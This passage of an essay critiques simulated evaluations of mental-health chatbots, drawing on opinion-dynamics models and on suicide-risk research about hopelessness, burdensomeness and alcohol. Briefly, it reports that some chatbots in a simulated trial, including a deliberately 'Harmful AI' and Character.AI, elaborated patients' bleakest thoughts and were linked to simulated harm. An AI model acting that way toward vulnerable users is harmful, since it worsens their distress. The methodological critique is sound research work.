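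*Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) lists several mechanisms besides repulsion that later modellers have used to produce two opposed camps. One is *biased assimilation*, in which people give more weight to evidence that confirms what they already think. Even attraction can leave a population polarised if people also make and break ties, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025). As with Schelling's model, reproducing a familiar pattern does not identify the mechanism behind it, and assuming a different mechanism may lead to different advice.

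Feliciani, Flache and Tolsma (2017), in *How, when and where can Spatial Segregation Induce Opinion Polarization?*, put two mechanisms into one simulator and compared the advice that follows from each. They placed 6,400 agents from two groups on a grid and used a procedure like Schelling's to create low, medium or high segregation. Agents talked only to their nearest neighbours, so more segregation meant less contact between the groups.

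Under their *negative influence* rule, similar agents attract each other and dissimilar ones repel each other. Similarity depends on both group and opinion. Under their *persuasive arguments* rule, agents never repel each other. An agent's opinion reflects the balance of arguments for and against that it remembers. At each meeting it picks up one argument from its partner and forgets one of its own, and arguments from similar partners have more effect. Like-minded agents therefore tend to give each other more reasons for what they already think.

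With negative influence, going from low to high segregation cut polarisation by 0.478 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. With persuasive arguments, the same change raised the index by 0.004, which was not statistically significant, though a second measure, the variance of opinions, did rise significantly. Contact between the groups therefore increases polarisation strongly under the first rule and reduces it very slightly under the second. The program is public on OpenABM as *Segregation and Opinion Polarization 1.0.0*, and users choose which of the two rules to run.

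The direction reverses, but only one of the effects is large enough to matter to a town council. That effect depends on repulsion, and the evidence for repulsion in real people is limited. Flache and colleagues report that many of the early experiments that seemed to show repulsion had weak methods, and that more recent ones did not find that dislike or dissimilarity consistently drives people's opinions apart.

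The choice of what to measure can also reverse a finding. Under negative influence, segregation reduced polarisation across the whole grid but widened the difference of opinion between neighbours from different groups. A researcher who measured only the difference between these neighbours would have reported from the same runs that segregation divides people.

### Why more runs do not help

Evaluators sensibly repeat their simulations to even out chance differences between runs. What repetition can achieve is clearer if the error in a reported risk is split in two:

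reported risk − true risk = (reported risk − simulator's long-run average) + (simulator's long-run average − true risk).

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as runs accumulate. The second is error in the simulator, which does not change with the number of runs. If an evaluator tests chatbots A and B ten thousand times with the hopelessness rule, the average risks will be very close to 2 and 4. But if real risk follows the sum of the two scores, the ranking will be wrong, however precise those averages are. Feliciani and colleagues ran their simulator 14,400 times, half with each rule, which shows what each rule implies but not which one people follow.

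Steenstra and colleagues used a formal stopping rule to judge whether thirty patients per counsellor were enough. For each measure, they drew 1,000 random samples with replacement at every sample size from 1 to 30 and calculated the width of the 95 per cent confidence interval at each size. They fitted a curve to these widths that flattens towards a minimum. They counted a measure as stable, or "saturated", once the interval had completed 95 per cent of the narrowing the curve predicted. This took 9.68 patient-counsellor pairings on average, and 22.9 for the most variable measure.

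This is generous even as a limit on sampling error. The confidence interval for an average keeps narrowing towards zero, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so the levelling-off is partly due to the shape of that curve. Going from 10 pairings to 30 should narrow the interval by about another 42 per cent. The rule also classed every measure as stable, including the suicide counts, which are far too small to rank the counsellors.

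The measures that stabilised fastest were counts of events that never occurred. When a count was zero for every patient, the rule typically required only one pairing. By this standard, the absence of seizures among chatbot C's users would be one of the best-established results in the evaluation, because the count was zero in every run.

Steenstra and colleagues say that saturation cannot prove an AI safe or rule out rare dangers, and they limit their claim of saturation to the patient population and AI models they tested. The claim should also be limited to the causal theory they used.

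*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026), a review of simulations built on language models, sets four minimum conditions for using such simulations even to explore ideas. The results must be stable across repeated runs, hold when the prompts are reworded, hold when the language model is changed, and be open to disproof by evidence. The review also warns of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulated environment makes agents seem credible although nobody has properly checked their behaviour. An elaborate stopping rule can create the same impression.

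### Results from assumptions that seemed not to matter

The assumptions discussed so far are ones that a designer would recognise as important. Modellers call these *core* assumptions. *Accessory* assumptions are those a designer makes only because the program cannot run without some choice, such as a grid size or a number of sessions. A striking result is an *artefact* if it is produced by an accessory assumption that the designer thought irrelevant.

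Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) distinguish artefacts from errors in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*. An error is a mismatch between the program and what its designer intended, such as a reversed sign that makes friendship raise the risk of suicide, and checking the code can reveal it. Even thorough checking can miss an artefact, because the program does what the designer intended and the designer is mistaken only about which part of it produced the result.

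The segregation study shows that a small assumption can be responsible for a finding. In its basic version, agents meet only others from their own neighbourhood. When Feliciani and colleagues let 1 per cent of meetings occur between random agents, negative influence produced strong polarisation at every level of segregation, and the large effect of segregation disappeared. They think the choice to have agents meet in pairs also contributed, because one hostile encounter can then start a cascade. Earlier work suggests that agents are steadier when they respond to several neighbours at once.

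The alcohol trial may also contain an artefact. Its main count adds up adverse outcomes over the weeks a patient stayed, so a counsellor who loses patients early has fewer weeks in which anything can go wrong.

Steenstra and colleagues report the first-session results relative to the Harmful AI condition, in which all thirty patients dropped out immediately. Readers can use these figures to estimate how many patients each other condition lost after one session and how the conditions compared in the first week.

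| Condition | Dropouts after session 1, of 30 | Adverse outcomes in week 1, compared with Harmful AI | Adverse outcomes over the whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Basic | 17 | 27 per cent fewer | 217 |
| Character.AI | 13 | 27 per cent fewer | 268 |
| Gemini MI | 12 | 26 per cent fewer | 262 |
| ChatGPT MI | 8 | 18 per cent fewer | 362 |
| Booklet | 2 | 32 per cent fewer | 489 |

Conditions that lost more patients almost always had fewer adverse outcomes in total. ChatGPT Basic, which the researchers call the safest model overall, lost more than half of its patients after one session. The booklet kept nearly all of its patients and had by far the most adverse outcomes in total, but it had the fewest in the first week, when every condition still had thirty patients.

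This also weakens the trial's most surprising result, that a prompt for motivational interviewing made GPT-5 more harmful. The prompted version had 67 per cent more adverse outcomes than the unprompted one over the whole trial, but only about 13 per cent more in the first week. The prompt may do some harm, but much of the difference could arise because patients stayed with the prompted version longer. The booklet's patients may also have truly fared badly in the later weeks, since their recovery scores fell over the sessions. Dividing each total by the number of simulated weeks it covers would be an easy first check.

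Steenstra and colleagues suspected this kind of effect in another measure. In the first session, patients of the Character.AI counsellor expressed an immediate intention to harm themselves about twelve times as often as patients of the Harmful AI. The researchers call this paradoxical and suggest that the Harmful AI's patients left before reaching that point. The same reasoning applies to the main count.

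The five-point scale is another assumption that can hide harm. A patient who starts with a hopelessness score of 5 cannot score higher, however cruel the counsellor is. The simulator is therefore least able to register increases in hopelessness among the patients who are already most hopeless.

### Does a simulation only return its assumptions?

A sceptic could say that these results were predictable, because a program can only produce what its instructions imply. On this view, an evaluator who assumes that hopelessness causes death and then reports deaths among hopeless simulated users has learned nothing.

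The objection is correct for some evaluations. If a designer programs simulated users so that dismissive replies raise hopelessness and hopelessness raises the risk of suicide, those assumptions already imply that a dismissive chatbot causes suicides, before anyone runs the program. A fair test of whether the objection applies is whether someone could have worked out the result with pencil and paper.

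A simulation's result follows from its assumptions, but often nobody could have predicted it from them. Based on earlier, much smaller models, Feliciani and colleagues expected segregation to increase polarisation when agents influence each other through persuasive arguments, but they found almost no effect. Flache and colleagues describe a case in which a few stubborn extremists sit in equal numbers at both ends of the scale and everyone else is moderate and open to influence. Although the rules favour neither side, nearly the whole population can end up at one extreme. The moderates first gather in the middle, then random fluctuations move them out of reach of one group of extremists, and the other group draws them in.

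Unforeseen consequences can also be evidence against a theory. If rules that look reasonable produce an absurd simulated world, at least one of them is probably wrong, and the designer might never have noticed without running the simulation.

Besides, an evaluation's designers do not assume the chatbot's replies. In the alcohol trial, the Character.AI counsellor itself generated the replies that elaborated on its patients' bleakest metaphors. The objection therefore has little force against findings about the chatbot's behaviour.

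When a language model supplies the causal theory, the simulator's results can easily surprise its designers, because they don't know what its assumptions are. Flache and colleagues quote a maxim from an earlier paper by Michael Macy and Andreas Flache: "If you don't know how you grew it, you didn't explain it." With Schelling's households or Feliciani's grid, a researcher can meet that standard by tracing a surprising result back to the rule that produced it. But when a language model outputs that a patient relapsed, the explanation it gives may not be the real reason for that output.

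Taillandier and colleagues add that believable dialogue does not show that a model represents how people make decisions, and that a simulation that confuses the two may fail under counterfactual conditions. Comparing chatbots A and B means estimating what would have happened to the same user with B instead of A, which is a counterfactual question. A simulated user can therefore sound convincing in both conversations even when the simulated difference in outcomes is wrong.

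The sceptic is right that an outcome finding is conditional. The runs with chatbots A and B show that A is safer if risk depends on hopelessness alone, and that B is safer if risk is the sum of hopelessness and isolation. Either finding could be useful to someone with evidence about which condition holds. It is a mistake to report that A is safer without stating the condition.

Some findings need less evidence of this kind. If a fourth chatbot left the user at 5 for both hopelessness and isolation, no chatbot could do worse under any of the four rules in the table. An evaluator who had tried all four rules could report this without knowing which rule was correct. The finding would still depend on whether the simulator was right to raise the two scores.

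## Checking each assumed link against evidence from people

An evaluator who reports that a chatbot drove simulated users to suicide usually assumes that the chatbot's messages make the user more hopeless and that hopelessness makes suicide more likely. Researchers have collected evidence on hopelessness and suicide for half a century, but a designer can cite dozens of their papers and still lack the evidence needed to build the simulator, because the researchers were studying different questions.

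Most studies of hopelessness and suicide test whether people who feel hopeless now die by suicide more often in later years than people who don't. This is a question about prediction, and answering it doesn't establish cause, which is whether someone's risk would fall if they became less hopeless. It also doesn't establish whether a person is in more danger over the next few days when they feel more hopeless than usual. Findings about depressed inpatients may not hold for other populations, such as people who drink too much.

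A link can pass one of these tests and fail another. Severe chronic pain might make people both hopeless and suicidal. Hopelessness would then predict suicide, but a chatbot that made someone more hopeful without relieving the pain would not lower their risk of suicide. The direction of a link can also depend on the timescale. People who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks, but each of them is more likely to have one during a hard run than at rest.

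In the simulated trial of AI counsellors, a patient's hopelessness changes during a session, and a language model then generates the patient's following week. Supporting that link would require evidence that a change in hopelessness affects the following week in people with alcohol problems. Most of the published evidence is about whether hopelessness predicts outcomes many years later in other groups.

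### What hopelessness predicts

Hopelessness is usually measured with the Beck Hopelessness Scale, which has twenty true-or-false statements such as "I might as well give up". In *Hopelessness and eventual suicide*, the psychiatrist Aaron Beck and colleagues (1985) tested whether the scale could identify people who would later kill themselves. They followed 207 patients who were in hospital because of suicidal thoughts, 14 of whom died by suicide over the next five to ten years. Of everything recorded in hospital, only the scale and a question about pessimism predicted these deaths. A score of 10 or more identified 91 per cent of the people who died.

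The pattern held among 1,958 outpatients at a cognitive therapy clinic, who were followed for an average of about three and a half years. Of the 1,161 who had scored 9 or more, 16 died by suicide, compared with one of the 797 who had scored lower. The risk was therefore about eleven times as high in the high-scoring group, but one more death among the low scorers would have cut that ratio to about five and a half. The scale also produced many false alarms, since 59 per cent of the people who did not die by suicide had scored 9 or more.

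The hopelessness scale seems to have worked less well for people who had already attempted suicide. In *Clinical Predictors of Eventual Suicide*, Beck and Steer followed 413 patients hospitalized after an attempt. Of ten clinical and demographic characteristics, only a diagnosis of alcoholism predicted suicide, though a measure of the precautions patients had taken during the attempt also did. The patients had filled in the hopelessness scale too, but Beck and Steer do not list it among the predictors.

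The wider literature is more discouraging. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies spanning fifty years, with 3,428 estimates of how well a given factor predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. The factors predicted all three only slightly better than chance. No category of risk factor did much better than the rest, and prediction had not improved over the fifty years.

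For hopelessness alone, the long-term studies published up to 2014 give pooled odds ratios of 2.19 for suicidal thoughts, 1.95 for suicide attempts and 1.98 for death by suicide. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. For a rare event such as suicide, an odds ratio of 2 means roughly double the risk. The true ratios are probably lower, because journals seem to have been more likely to publish studies that found an effect.

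Later studies differ on whether hopelessness predicts suicide attempts. Qiu, Klonsky and Klein followed 142 depressed patients for ten years and found that hopelessness predicted suicidal thoughts but not attempts (*Hopelessness predicts suicide ideation but not attempts*). *Clinical predictors of suicidal ideation, suicide attempts and suicide death*, a 2023 meta-analysis of people with depressive disorders, reports that hopelessness predicted both, but thoughts more robustly. It also mentions another recent meta-analysis that found no significant relationship between hopelessness and suicidal behaviour.

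*Predicting six month follow‐up of suicidal thoughts and attempts among youth* (2026) includes results for 652 anxious young people who had come to an emergency department. Each extra point on the hopelessness questionnaire multiplied the odds of suicidal thoughts by 1.03 and the odds of a suicide attempt by 1.01, the latter statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Because these ratios are per point, comparing them directly with the pooled figures would be misleading. The same model included depression, which predicted both outcomes better than hopelessness did.

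Steenstra and colleagues list the same causes for suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths. The human evidence gives a designer more reason to trust the link from hopelessness to suicidal thoughts than the link to attempts, although the pooled ratios for the two are close.

### How a real risk factor can predict so badly

Suppose a factor doubles a yearly suicide risk of 20 in 100,000. Of 100,000 people with the factor, 40 will die by suicide that year. A doctor who predicted suicide for all of them would be wrong about 99,960, or 99.96 per cent, even though the factor does double the risk.

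Most of the deaths can also occur among people who don't have such a factor. If 200,000 people in a city of a million have it, 80 of them will die by suicide in a year, along with 160 of the 800,000 who don't. A screening test based on the factor would have classed two thirds of those who died as safe. Still, if the factor causes the extra risk, removing it from everyone would prevent 40 of the 240 deaths, or one in six.

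Designers can therefore keep a link in a simulator even if it predicts poorly, but they have reason not to make it very strong. The equation invented earlier to illustrate an explicit link shows how easily a designer can make one too strong. It sets the weekly probability of a suicide attempt at 1 per cent for each point of hopelessness above 1, on a scale from 1 to 5. A simulated patient who stays at 5 has an 88 per cent chance of making an attempt within a year, even though the weekly probability looks modest.

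*Interpersonal theory of suicide* (Forkmann, Glaesmer and colleagues, 2020) reports on patients who had arrived at thirteen German hospitals with severe suicidal thoughts or after a suicide attempt. Few groups are at higher risk. Of the 175 patients with full information a year later, 43 had made an attempt, or about 25 per cent. Spread evenly over the year, that is roughly half a per cent a week, which is less than the equation gives a patient whose hopelessness is only 2. The equation also gives a patient at 1 no risk, whereas the human studies suggest that people who are not hopeless have perhaps half the risk of people who are.

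### Would lowering hopelessness lower the risk?

Follow-up studies can't settle this, however long they last, because the researchers only observe who is hopeless. They can adjust for other explanations. The 2023 meta-analysis cites work in which hopelessness predicted suicidal thoughts less strongly after adjustment for symptoms such as depression and anxiety, which fits the idea that depression causes both hopelessness and suicidal thoughts. But if hopelessness makes people depressed, and depression makes them suicidal, adjusting for depression removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

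It would be better to run a randomised trial, giving half the participants a treatment that reduces hopelessness and counting the suicides in each group. But suicide is rare even among psychiatric patients. *Risk Factors for Suicide in Psychiatric Outpatients* (Brown, Beck and colleagues, 2000) reports 49 suicides among 6,891 outpatients in a twenty-year study. A trial would need about 118,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a treatment that halves a yearly risk of 40 in 100,000.

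Suicide attempts are a more practical outcome. Among patients like the German inpatients, a quarter of whom make an attempt within a year, about 150 people in each arm of a trial would be enough to detect a halving in attempts. But a treatment that reduces hopelessness may also improve sleep, reduce drinking and provide regular company. If attempts fell, the trial would show that the treatment works, but not that it works by reducing hopelessness, as a simulator with a link from hopelessness to suicide assumes.

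### From one day to the next

The pooled studies of hopelessness and depression followed people for nine years on average, usually after measuring the risk factor once. Almost none examined how a change in hopelessness affects risk. Researchers study changes over hours and days with *ecological momentary assessment*, in which people report their feelings on a phone, often several times a day.

*Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Harm Thoughts and Behaviors* (Winstone, Heron and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 53 such studies, typically of about fifty people over two weeks. Almost every psychological factor was associated with suicidal or self-harming thoughts and behaviour at the same moment. This doesn't show which came first, since suicidal thoughts could make a person feel hopeless. The review also found some evidence that hopelessness and lack of belonging predicted these thoughts and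 behaviours at a later report.

Winstone and colleagues also collected figures on how much of the variation in each factor occurs within people rather than as stable differences between them. In clinical samples, the share within people was 26 to 56 per cent for thoughts about the future, 14 to 60 per cent for burdensomeness and 4 to 57 per cent for belonging. A designer can calculate the same share from a simulator's logs. If nearly all the variation in simulated hopelessness occurs within patients, the update rule is probably too sensitive to individual messages.

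The best evidence on whether hopelessness comes before suicidal thoughts is from Kivelä, Fried and colleagues (2024), in *Examining contemporaneous and temporal associations of real-time suicidal ideation using network analysis*. In their study, 82 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt reported their feelings four times a day for three weeks. When people felt more hopeless at one report, they tended to have more *passive* suicidal thoughts, such as a wish to be dead, at the next report a few hours later. Passive thoughts also predicted later *active* thoughts about killing oneself.

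However, Kivelä and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rath and colleagues that used the same kind of analysis and got a different result. Seventy-four psychiatric inpatients reported ten times a day for six days. Of the factors studied, including hopelessness, only burdensomeness predicted later suicidal thoughts. Both studies were small and measured suicidal thoughts, not attempts, so neither shows that a hopeless day makes an attempt more likely that week.

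### Burdensomeness and lack of belonging

Two of the simulated trial's state variables, perceived burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness, are central to Thomas Joiner's *interpersonal theory of suicide*. According to Joiner, feeling like a burden or feeling cut off from others is enough to make a person wish to be dead. When both feelings are present and seem permanent, the person actively wants to die by suicide. Few people act on that wish, because acting also requires *capability*, meaning a high tolerance for pain and little fear of death. People can acquire this capability through self-injury, combat or abuse.

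Steenstra and colleagues track burdensomeness, belonging and hopelessness, but not capability for suicide. Their written theory therefore includes Joiner's explanation of why people want to die, but not his explanation of why most of them don't attempt suicide. A simulated patient who is terrified of death has the same state variables as one who has lost that fear.

The evidence for Joiner's theory is moderate. Chu, Buchman-Schmitt and colleagues (2017) combined 122 samples in *The interpersonal theory of suicide*. They found that burdensomeness combined with a lack of belonging was associated with suicidal thoughts, and that these two combined with capability were associated with a larger number of past attempts. Both effects were modest. The result about attempts is also harder to interpret because the attempts came before the measurements. A suicide attempt could leave a person feeling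 more of a burden, and Joiner himself holds that it increases capability.

Forkmann and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring all three factors first and then waiting a year. The combination of factors did not predict suicide attempts, but burdensomeness did by itself. An increase of one standard deviation in burdensomeness multiplied the odds of an attempt by 2.34. In about 73 per cent of pairs of one patient who later attempted suicide and one who did not, the first had the higher burdensomeness score. That is respectable for suicide research, but the result comes from a single study that lost 43 per cent of its participants before the analysis.

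None of this determines how a simulator should combine the scores. Joiner's theory requires several factors to be high at once, but Chu and colleagues found that other ways of arranging the same variables were about equally useful for predicting risk. Other factors may also weaken these links. In *Daily Meaning in Life Buffers the Within‐Person Relationships Between Perceived Burdensomeness*, Cenkner, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied 37 adults in a therapy programme over 21 days. Burdensomeness and lack of belonging had a weaker relationship with the next day's suicidal thoughts when people felt that their lives had meaning. The simulated trial has no variable for meaning, so a counsellor who helped a patient find meaning could reduce the written risk only by changing another score.

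A ratio from a human study is also hard to transfer to a simulator if the two measure the variable differently. *Longitudinal associations between loneliness and outcomes of Common Mental Disorders (CMDs)*, a review from October 2026, gives a pooled odds ratio of 2.16 across six studies. Whether the researchers had measured loneliness in categories or on a continuous scale accounted for about 92 per cent of the variation between the studies' results. The 2.16 would therefore have no clear meaning in a simulator rule that uses a five-point loneliness score.

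### People who drink

Much of this research excludes or includes few people like those simulated in the trial. Kivelä and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone with severe substance dependence. So their finding that hopelessness comes before suicidal thoughts may not hold for someone whose hopelessness rises and falls with drinking and withdrawal.

In *Predictors and Correlates of Suicide Attempts Over 5 Years*, Preuss and Schuckit (2003) studied the right population, interviewing 1,237 Americans with alcohol dependence twice, five years apart. Those who attempted suicide between the interviews tended to be younger and were more likely to have attempted it before, to be separated or divorced, and to have a psychiatric disorder induced by alcohol or drugs. A character description can include all of these, but none is a state variable in the simulated trial, and three are things no chatbot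 could change in a month.

The written theory has no link from drinking to suicide, and the human evidence gives more reason to add one. In Beck and Steer's study, patients with alcoholism were more than five times as likely to die by suicide as the other patients. But that ratio compares people with and without the diagnosis, and all the simulated patients have it, so it does not show how much a single relapse raises the risk for someone who already has a drinking problem.

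*The Interaction Between Alcohol Misuse and Belongingness on Suicidal Ideation* (2025) cites research in which feelings of burdensomeness and belonging partly explain the association between alcohol use and suicide risk, including among firefighters. If drinking drives away friends and family, and their absence makes a person suicidal, the simulator needs a link from drinking to belonging and another from belonging to suicide risk.

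### From a message to hopelessness

Steenstra and colleagues cite only general theories of appraisal and emotion for the link from the counsellor's messages to the patient's state. Conversation can affect hopelessness, which fell faster in depressed patients treated with cognitive therapy than in those treated with an antidepressant drug. But that evidence comes from a course of professional therapy, and a designer needs evidence about the effect of a chatbot's replies.

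Researchers could run a randomised trial to test whether chatbots make users feel more hopeless. A survey might find a link only because people who already feel hopeless use chatbots more. The trial would be far easier to run than one that counts suicides, because hopelessness is common and can change within weeks. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in hopelessness of 0.3 standard deviations between the users of two chatbots, researchers would need about 175 people in each group. An ethics committee would be more likely to approve the trial for people who are not in crisis, but the results might not apply to people who are.

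A trial can support only the links whose variables it measures. After weeks of chatbot use, a trial might naturally measure mood, loneliness and dependence on the chatbot. Loneliness is close to thwarted belongingness, a variable in the simulated trial. Mood differs from hopelessness, since some severely depressed patients are only mildly hopeless. Dependence has no matching variable in the simulated trial, so evidence that chatbots increase it would reveal a gap in the theory. A designer could not learn from any of these three measures how chatbots affect burdensomeness, self-efficacy, distress tolerance or craving.

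Even a trial that measured hopelessness directly would not supply an update rule for the simulator. Suppose people exchange 400 messages with a chatbot over four weeks and end up 0.2 points more hopeless, on a five-point scale, than a comparison group. Each message then added an average of 0.0005 points. A simulator that changes the score in whole points could match this result if one user in five rose by one point over the month. Yet in the designers' example of how a simulated patient works, a single unwelcome suggestion raises hopelessness from 4 to 5.

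An average can hide serious harm that a few messages do to a few people while the rest have no effect. To detect such harm, a trial would need measurements close in time to the messages, perhaps by combining a randomised comparison of chatbots with several phone reports a day. The chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed have enough detail about timing, but those users were not randomly assigned to a chatbot.

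### Why use such uncertain theories?

If a designer responded to this evidence by leaving hopelessness, burdensomeness and belonging out of the simulator, the links would come from the language model instead, so the evaluation still would not be neutral. Nobody could compare those links with human evidence until someone had identified them.

The written theories are also among the best available. In the pooled long-term studies, few factors predicted death by suicide, and hopelessness had the largest odds ratio among them. Among the German inpatients, burdensomeness predicted attempts over the following year, though the full combination of factors in Joiner's theory did not.

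Franklin and colleagues' results do not refute these theories either. They note that the studies they combined rarely examined several risk factors together and lasted almost ten years on average, so the studies were not even approximate tests of most theories of suicide. Hopelessness might be very dangerous for two weeks in someone who is also isolated and unafraid of death. A researcher who measured hopelessness once and counted deaths over the next ten years could easily miss this.

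This is a good argument for writing the theories into a simulator as hypotheses, but it does not establish that their causal claims are true. Terms such as "thwarted belongingness" can make an assumed link look better supported than it is. Designers can reduce this risk by publishing a grade for the evidence behind each link alongside the results.

The grade of evidence needed depends on the claim. To report that one chatbot would cause more suicides than another, an evaluator needs good evidence that every link between the message and the death is causal. Strong evidence that one step predicts the next is not a substitute. Confidence in the whole chain also falls with each uncertain link. An evaluator who is 50 per cent confident in each of two links, for unrelated reasons, should be only 25 per cent confident that both hold.

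In the table below, "supported" means human studies mostly agree, "mixed" means they conflict or are few and small, and "open" means the evidence discussed here does not answer the question.

| Link | Prediction over years | Cause | Timing within a person | People with alcohol problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's message to hopelessness | Open | Open, though cognitive therapy can lower hopelessness | Open | Open |
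| Chatbot's message to the other state variables | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Hopelessness to suicidal thoughts | Supported | Open | Mixed | Open |
| Hopelessness to suicide attempt | Mixed | Open | Open | Open |
| Hopelessness to death by suicide | Supported, at about double the risk | Open | Open | Open |
| Burdensomeness to suicidal thoughts | Supported | Open | Mixed | Mixed |
| Burdensomeness to suicide attempt | Mixed | Open | Open | Open |
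| Lack of belonging to suicidal thoughts | Mixed | Open | Mixed | Mixed |
| Lack of belonging to suicide attempt | Mixed | Open | Open | Open |
| Burdensomeness or lack of belonging to death by suicide | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Alcoholism to death by suicide (not in the written theory) | Supported | Open | Open | Does not distinguish between them |
| Previous attempt to later attempt (not in the written theory) | Supported | A chatbot cannot change it | Does not vary from day to day | Supported |

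## Using control conditions to see what the simulator produces by itself

Human studies haven't settled most of the causal links in the alcohol trial, so a designer can't calculate from those studies how many relapses or suicides a simulator should produce. The designer can much more easily measure how many it produces when the chatbot has little effect on them. Experimenters do this with *control conditions*, runs where they already know part of the answer.

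Four controls are useful. An inert condition, which should do the simulated user little harm or good, shows the simulator's background level of harm. A deliberately harmful condition tests whether the simulator reacts to bad treatment at all. Entering the same chatbot twice, as if it were two chatbots, shows how large a difference chance can produce. Different answers to questions about fixed traits, such as whether the user's father drank, can show that two chatbots were in effect talking to different people.

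### Patients with nobody to talk to

In the trial by Steenstra and colleagues, the inert condition was a self-help booklet. Four of the thirty simulated patients given the booklet died by suicide, the same number as with Character.AI, although a booklet can't insult a patient or agree that life is hopeless.

The simulator therefore produces suicides even without a chatbot, so a suicide after a bad conversation does not by itself show that the conversation contributed to it. Steenstra and colleagues nevertheless say that Character.AI contributed directly to one patient's death. To test this, they could return the simulator to the end of that session and generate the following week several hundred times, then do the same with a chapter of the booklet in place of the session. The difference between the two suicide rates would estimate how much the conversation raised the risk of suicide within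 the simulation.

The simulated patients in the booklet condition also got worse over the sessions on the recovery questionnaire, whereas real drinkers who receive a leaflet tend to improve. *The Effectiveness of Alcohol Screening and Brief Intervention in Emergency Departments* (Drummond, Deluca and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of 1,204 people in nine English hospitals who drank enough to risk or damage their health. In the group that received brief feedback and a leaflet, the share drinking at a low-risk level rose from 14.9 per cent to 27.6 per cent after six months and 35.0 per cent after a year. Even if every patient the researchers lost touch with was still drinking too much, the shares would have been about 19 and 22 per cent.

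One other group received the leaflet and five minutes of advice, and another received the leaflet, advice and an offer of twenty minutes of counselling. Neither did significantly better, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large benefit. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* describes a sister trial in general practices, where drinking also fell in every group.

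The leaflet may not have caused any of this improvement. People often arrive at an emergency department at a low point, and some would have cut down anyway. But unaided recovery would also be a problem for the simulator, because its patients don't seem to recover without help. The comparison is rough, since the hospital patients were probably less ill than the simulated ones and had months to improve instead of weeks. It gives us reason to suspect that the simulator is too pessimistic, but it doesn't measure by how much.

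A booklet is also an imperfect inert condition, because it differs from a chatbot in several ways at once. Steenstra and colleagues mention another possible baseline, a simple program that offers only generic reflections. Comparing it with the booklet would help separate the effect of getting any reply from the effect of what a good or bad counsellor says. An evaluator could also generate four weeks of the patient's life without any sessions.

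### Two suicides per person-year

Leaving out the Harmful AI condition, 13 patients died in 339 simulated weeks. Those weeks add up to about 6.5 *person-years*, where one person-year is one person observed for a year or two people for six months each. The suicide rate is therefore

13 deaths ÷ 6.5 person-years = 2 deaths per person-year.

At a constant rate of 2 per person-year, patients would survive for six months on average. In *The annual trend of suicide rates from 2010 to 2021*, Myhre, Rognli and colleagues (2024) used national registers to count 565 suicides in 164,325 person-years among Norwegian patients with alcohol use disorder, or about 0.0034 per person-year. The simulated rate is roughly 580 times as high. At the Norwegian rate, Steenstra and colleagues would have had to run their trial about 45 times to expect one suicide.

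Chance doesn't explain the gap. If only seven simulated patients had died, the rate would still have been about 300 times the Norwegian one. Severity of illness doesn't explain it either, because the Norwegian patients were all in contact with specialist services, while only three of the thirty patients in each simulated condition belonged to the most severe type.

The simulated suicide rate, 200,000 per 100,000 person-years, is far above real rates even if the simulated month represents an unusually dangerous time. One of the most dangerous times is the first week after leaving a psychiatric hospital. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* cites a meta-analysis that puts the rate in that week at 3,000 per 100,000 person-years. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* reports a rate between about 1,100 and 1,300 among American veterans.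 An editorial, *Mortality Risk and Related Adverse Outcomes Following Discharge From Inpatient Psychiatric Care*, gives a figure above 4,000 for men and calls such rates higher than in any other well-known risk group. The simulated rate is about fifty times the editorial's figure for men.

### Whether comparisons survive a wrong death rate

If the purpose is to compare chatbots, an error in the overall rate may or may not matter, depending on how the simulator distorts the rate.

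Suppose the true suicide risk is 1 in 1,000 for chatbot A's users and 2 in 1,000 for chatbot B's. If the simulator multiplies every risk by 50, it gives 5 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B. B's risk is still twice A's, and the error makes the difference easier to detect, because about 430 simulated users per chatbot are enough for an 80 per cent chance of finding it.

But the simulator might instead add 8 percentage points to every risk, for example because the language model tends to write dramatic stories about drinkers. The risks would then be 8.1 per cent for A and 8.2 per cent for B. B would look about 1 per cent more dangerous than A instead of twice as dangerous, and an evaluator would need more than a million simulated users per chatbot to detect the difference.

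The worst case is an error that affects the two chatbots differently. Suppose A, the safer one, asks users directly about suicide. Its transcripts then contain more talk of suicide, and a language model that reads them may simulate more suicides in the following week. If this adds 8 percentage points to A's simulated risk and nothing to B's, the simulator gives 8.1 per cent for A and 0.2 per cent for B, so A wrongly appears less safe than B.

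The trial's death rate alone isn't enough to tell which kind of error the trial has, and the true difference between its counsellors is unknown. A wrong overall level therefore doesn't necessarily invalidate a ranking, but an evaluator who wants to keep the ranking has to argue that the error affects every chatbot in the same way.

### Dividing harms by time

The booklet's total of 489 adverse outcomes is hard to compare with the chatbots' totals because so few of the booklet's patients left after the first session, and Steenstra and colleagues don't describe adjusting for the number of sessions.

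Hospital researchers have a similar problem. *Risk Estimates and Risk Factors Related to Psychiatric Inpatient Suicide* explains that some studies count suicides per admission, others per patient and a few per person-year. Rates per patient are higher than rates per admission because the same patient can be admitted more than once. Groups can be meaningfully compared only if their rates use the same denominator. Person-years account for how long each patient was at risk.

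Steenstra and colleagues report the total number of sessions but not the number in each condition, so the weekly rates are unknown. It is still possible to work out what they would have to be. The booklet and the four chatbots had 339 sessions between them, with one simulated week after each. If the booklet's patients completed *n* sessions, the chatbots' patients completed 339 − *n*. The chatbots had 1,109 adverse outcomes in total, so the booklet has the lower weekly rate if

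489 ÷ *n* < 1,109 ÷ (339 − *n*),

which is true when *n* is at least 104. Thirty patients with four sessions each could have had 120. Two left after the first session, which reduces the maximum to 114. If all the others had left after the second, the total would have been 58.

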